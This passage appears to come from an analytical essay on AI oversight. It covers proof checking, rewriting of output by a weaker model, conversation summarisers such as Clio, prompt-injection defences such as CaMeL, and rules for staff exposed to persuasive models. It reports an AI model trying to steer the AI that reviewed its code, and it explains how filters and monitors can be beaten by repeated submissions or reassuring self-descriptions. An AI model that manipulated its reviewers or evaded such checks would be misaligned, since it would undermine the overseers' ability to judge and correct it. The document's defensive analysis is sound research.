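The mathematician Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, disagrees. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that the classification of finite simple groups already ran to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician could fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI-written proofs as they have interpreted long human ones. That answers the claim that AI makes understanding impossible, but the medallists worry more that people will stop taking the time to understand.

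Formal checking does not have to replace understanding. In 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the 25, asked others to check one of his proofs, which he still slightly doubted. The team that checked it in Lean also found ways to simplify it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) also support a large effort to formalize mathematics in Lean, but warn that a hasty one would more likely do lasting damage than good.

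For an overseer, the loss of understanding matters most after the decision. Suppose she approves a change because a kernel checked a proof that the change can't switch off the log. The proof assumes that only one program writes to the log, and six months later engineers add a second. Someone who had followed the argument might remember why that matters. An overseer who never reads proofs should at least read their assumptions, and have someone check them again whenever the system changes.

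### Filters and rewriting by another model

A proof-checking kernel cannot verify a sixty-page argument for dropping an approval step, so an overseer who wants to read less of it needs another reader to cut or rewrite it. That reader will often be a second AI model.

One proposal for handling very persuasive AI systems is to have a weaker model rephrase everything a new model writes, at least at first or when there are signs of manipulation. The weaker model would also rephrase what people write, so that the new model learns less about them that it could exploit. Developers would have to avoid training the new model on users' reactions to the rephrased text, since this would reward it for writing things that remain persuasive after rephrasing.

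Rewriting can remove flattery, urgency and vivid language, but it may do much less to reduce persuasion by facts. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of claims largely explained how far people's views moved, so a rewrite that keeps every claim probably keeps much of the effect. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. A simple experiment would show one group a persuasive text and another group a weaker model's rewrite of it, then compare how far each group's views moved.

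A short summary gives the overseer fewer claims to read, but the summariser chooses which ones. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee studied 4,900 summaries that ten AI models had written of scientific texts. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to generalise more broadly than the research justified. Asking the models for accuracy tended to make them overgeneralise more. Newer models may do better, but if one shortened "The change passed in the twelve cases we tried" to "the change passes", the overseer would have no sign that a qualification was missing.

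A filter that only removes passages makes fewer errors of this kind, because it doesn't write anything. It works best when someone can say beforehand what it should remove, such as working code for a break-in. Slant is much harder to remove, because it can come from the choice of facts even when no single sentence is objectionable.

A writer can also mislead the filter. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be favourable, some in white text on a white background. A human reader would not have seen the instructions, and they would not have influenced her if she had. In the British safety test, Claude Mythos 5 similarly tried to steer an AI that it expected to review its code. A filter therefore protects the overseer from persuasion only by exposing another reader to it, and that reader has its own weaknesses.

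A filter offers less protection when the system can try repeatedly. If the filter stops nine slanted reports in ten, and the system can submit twenty different versions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The overseer can prevent this by accepting only one version, and by not showing the system the filter's verdicts or training it on them. She can also use a filter from a different developer, since two models with the same training may miss the same things.

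A weaker model may be less likely than a stronger one to share the aims of the model it is checking, but it is also more likely to miss a subtle trick. An overseer can't get rid of this trade-off, but she can measure part of it by planting known distortions in some reports and counting how many get past the checker.

### Summaries of conversations that nobody reads in full

Developers also use models to learn what is happening across millions of conversations. Anthropic's system Clio, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, works roughly as follows.

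1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other private details.

2. Software groups conversations with similar summaries.

3. A model gives each group a title and a description.

4. Software discards groups that come from too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private details.

5. Staff browse the groups, from broad subjects down to narrow ones.

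Clio was designed to protect users' privacy, but it also greatly reduces how much AI-written text a person reads. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 artificial conversations whose subjects they knew. It reconstructed the mix of subjects with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. In real use, Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that were producing text to manipulate search engines. No single conversation clearly broke the rules, so a person reading them one at a time could easily have missed the network.

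Step 4 is a drawback for an overseer looking for serious incidents, because it must discard rare cases to protect privacy, and the worst conduct is often rare. Anthropic knew of four cases of unauthorised access among hundreds of millions of test transcripts. Four transcripts would be too few to form a group, so Clio would either drop them or merge them into a large group with a harmless title such as "security exercises".

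The test with artificial conversations is also weak evidence about deception, because nobody wrote them to mislead the summariser. If a model described its own conduct in reassuring terms, the summary could repeat that description, and the conversation would be grouped with thousands of harmless ones. Summaries like Clio's are good for finding common patterns, but they can't replace a targeted search for known signs of trouble or a random sample that people read in full.

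### Agents that plan without reading

A related problem affects software agents that read email or web pages. An attacker can plant instructions in the text, such as an order to forward private files, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. This attack is called prompt injection. One defence is never to show the text to the model that makes decisions.

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the basic pattern, which uses two models, in 2023. The first takes the user's request, makes the plan and can use tools, but never receives text from outside. The second reads the outside text but has no tools. An ordinary program passes material between them under labels. If the user asks for a summary of her latest email, the first model writes an instruction to summarise "item 1" (the email) and show her "item 2" (the summary). The second model writes the summary, and the first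 never receives the text of either item.

This keeps an attacker from changing the plan, but not from changing the data it uses. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a document to Bob, whose address is in the notes from their last meeting. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace the address, and the agent will follow the plan and send the document to the wrong person.

CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, also deals with this. The first model writes its plan as a short computer program. A special interpreter runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it. Before any action with consequences, such as sending a document, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy. If the policy doesn't allow a confidential document to go to an address taken from editable notes, the interpreter stops and can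 ask the user. This protection holds even if an attacker completely deceives the second model.

Debenedetti and colleagues ran CaMeL on a standard set of tasks, so the effect of not reading on an agent's performance is better known for CaMeL than for most measures. An agent without the defence completed 84 per cent of the tasks, and one with CaMeL completed 77 per cent, or one-twelfth fewer. The agent with CaMeL also processed nearly three times as much text to complete a task. In an earlier version of the paper, it completed only 67 per cent, so better models and engineering can reduce the loss in performance.

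Whether CaMeL is worth using depends on how often attacks would otherwise succeed and how much harm each would do. If a completed task has a value of 1 and a successful attack does 50 units of harm, giving up 0.07 per task is worthwhile once attacks would otherwise succeed in more than 0.07/50 of tasks, or about 1 in 700. This leaves out the extra computing and assumes that CaMeL stops every attack.

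No agent could do some of the lost tasks without reading. If the user asks an agent to do whatever an email requests, the plan depends on the email, so a planner that can't see the email can't make the plan. CaMeL also doesn't protect the user from false content. If an attacker writes a misleading email, the second model may produce a misleading summary, which the user will read. If the interpreter prompts her for permission too often, she may start approving requests without checking them.

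An overseer could use the same division of labour with the sixty-page report. Before anyone opens it, she writes down how she will decide and which facts she needs, such as the number of failed tests and the date of the last incident. A colleague who has no say in the decision reads the report and fills in a form with those facts. She never sees the report's arguments, and she can have the facts checked against the original logs. In CaMeL, the second model can signal that it didn't find enough information, but can't explain why. Similarly, the form could have a box for her colleague to tick if the report contains something nobody planned for, which would send the report to a security team.

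### A few readers with no other access

The proposal for rewriting by a weaker model also includes detailed rules for staff. Its main recommendation is that a developer should appoint a small group, called "model whisperers", and let only them interact with a newly trained model until it has passed checks for manipulation. They would have no other power, so they could not write code for the company's systems or change anyone's access. The job itself would therefore limit the reader's options, a precaution that also protected Google in the Lemoine case.

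Other rules limit what the whisperers see and for how long. Preliminary testing would use only text, and the developer would then introduce images, audio and video, in that order. The whisperers would exchange less than one message every four minutes and take an hour's break after each hour of work. They would work in pairs, and the two partners would have very different backgrounds and could not talk to each other directly. One would have to approve each reply before the other saw it. The model would keep no memory of them. The company would screen them for psychological health, repeat the screening every few months, and never move them to jobs with access to the model's internals.

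The limit of one message every four minutes still allows the model to write a lot. If its replies were as long as the AI's were against the debaters, it would write about 4,400 words an hour, roughly seven times what a model wrote in a typical chat in the study by Chen and colleagues. A cap on words would restrict the model more directly.

Having two people read an output helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If a text misleads each of them one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, it misleads both one time in a hundred. But they read the same text, so their mistakes may be correlated. If the second reader is misled half the time that the first is, the text misleads both one time in twenty.

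The proposal states three assumptions. The first is that persuasion is hard to detect, which the author considered slightly less likely than not. The second is that persuasion works gradually, so no single short message can overwhelm a reader. The third is that it doesn't spread, so a person whom the model has persuaded can't persuade her colleagues in the same way.

The third assumption is the most doubtful, because a selection of true facts is easy to repeat, even if a charming manner may be hard to pass on. A whisperer who has read a slanted argument can repeat it in good faith in a memo to the board, which will trust it more because it comes from a colleague. Removing her access to the company's systems wouldn't prevent this. The board could ask her for test results and recorded observations instead of a recommendation, or hear from someone who had examined the model without talking to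 it.

The rules also concentrate exposure on fewer people, each of whom reads much more of the model's output. This makes matters worse if the output itself is harmful to read. Screening readers may help, though nobody knows which traits make a person hard for an AI to persuade.

None of these rules has been tested. According to the proposal, testing them is difficult because no AI far more persuasive than people is available, and very persuasive humans are expensive to hire. The proposal suggests training a strong model to steer conversations with a weak one, which would stand in for the human reader. But it predicts that the strong model would probably find odd inputs that confuse the weak one, and these would reveal little about human conversations. Some of the rules could still be tested in ordinary experiments with current models. Researchers could limit the pace of conversation or require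 a second person's approval, and see whether participants' opinions moved less.

### Reason first, and stop after 90 minutes

Rules for model whisperers would apply to a handful of people at a few companies. GPAI Policy Lab's 2026 policy, *Protecting Cognitive Integrity*, sets four restrictions for staff who use AI every day. The organisation worries that constant use will gradually weaken the judgement its AI policy work requires.

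- Staff do not ask AI to make value judgements, such as whether to publish a note or who is right in a disagreement. They may ask it for arguments on both sides.

- They do not use AI at work to manage emotions or relationships, or for metaphysical conversations.

- They stop if they have spent more than 90 minutes with AI on the same high-stakes topic without talking to a person. Mechanical work such as formatting and debugging is exempt.

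- They do not turn to AI as the first step in reasoning or analysis. They work out a plan and arguments alone, and then may use AI to test them.

The policy also lists warning signs, some of which only colleagues can notice. One is that a person's written work stays as good or improves while she becomes less able to defend it aloud. Anyone who notices a sign in herself should go back to doing the task without AI and tell a colleague or manager.

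There is little evidence for the specific rules. The recorded cases of delusion do involve long conversations, which supports having some limit. But conversations far shorter than 90 minutes changed people's opinions in the persuasion experiments, so the 90-minute limit can at best prevent harm that develops more slowly. The rule to reason first might preserve skill over the years, though forming a view first made no systematic difference to decisions in the loan experiment. GPAI Policy Lab calls the policy a first version, asks for criticism, and argues that too much caution probably does less harm than too little.

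Readers who replied mostly supported the idea but questioned some of its limits. One pointed out that a writer may draft a text, ask AI for criticism, revise it and repeat, which can easily take more than 90 minutes and produce a better text. The same reader asked whether the rule to reason first forbids giving an AI some half-formed thoughts and asking it to find relevant research. The policy permits using AI for research but doesn't define when a search counts as starting an argument.

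Others defended uses that the policy discourages. One reader, with a friend's permission, gave Claude a conversation in which the two kept misunderstanding each other, and found its diagnosis helpful. Complaining to an AI first might also help someone raise a grievance more constructively, especially if everyone on the team has a stake in the dispute. Another reader saw no harm in letting an AI arbitrate when both sides agree. If the dispute is about how much freedom to give an AI system, though, an overseer should not let that system or another version of it settle the matter.

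The objection about drafting matters most in practice, because a time limit stops useful sessions as well as harmful ones. An organisation could vary the limit by type of task, or require a short conversation with a colleague at 90 minutes and then let the person continue, which the policy's wording seems to allow. To test whether the rules help, it could have staff defend a sample of their work aloud every few months, before colleagues who don't know which teams follow the policy, and compare the teams after a year.
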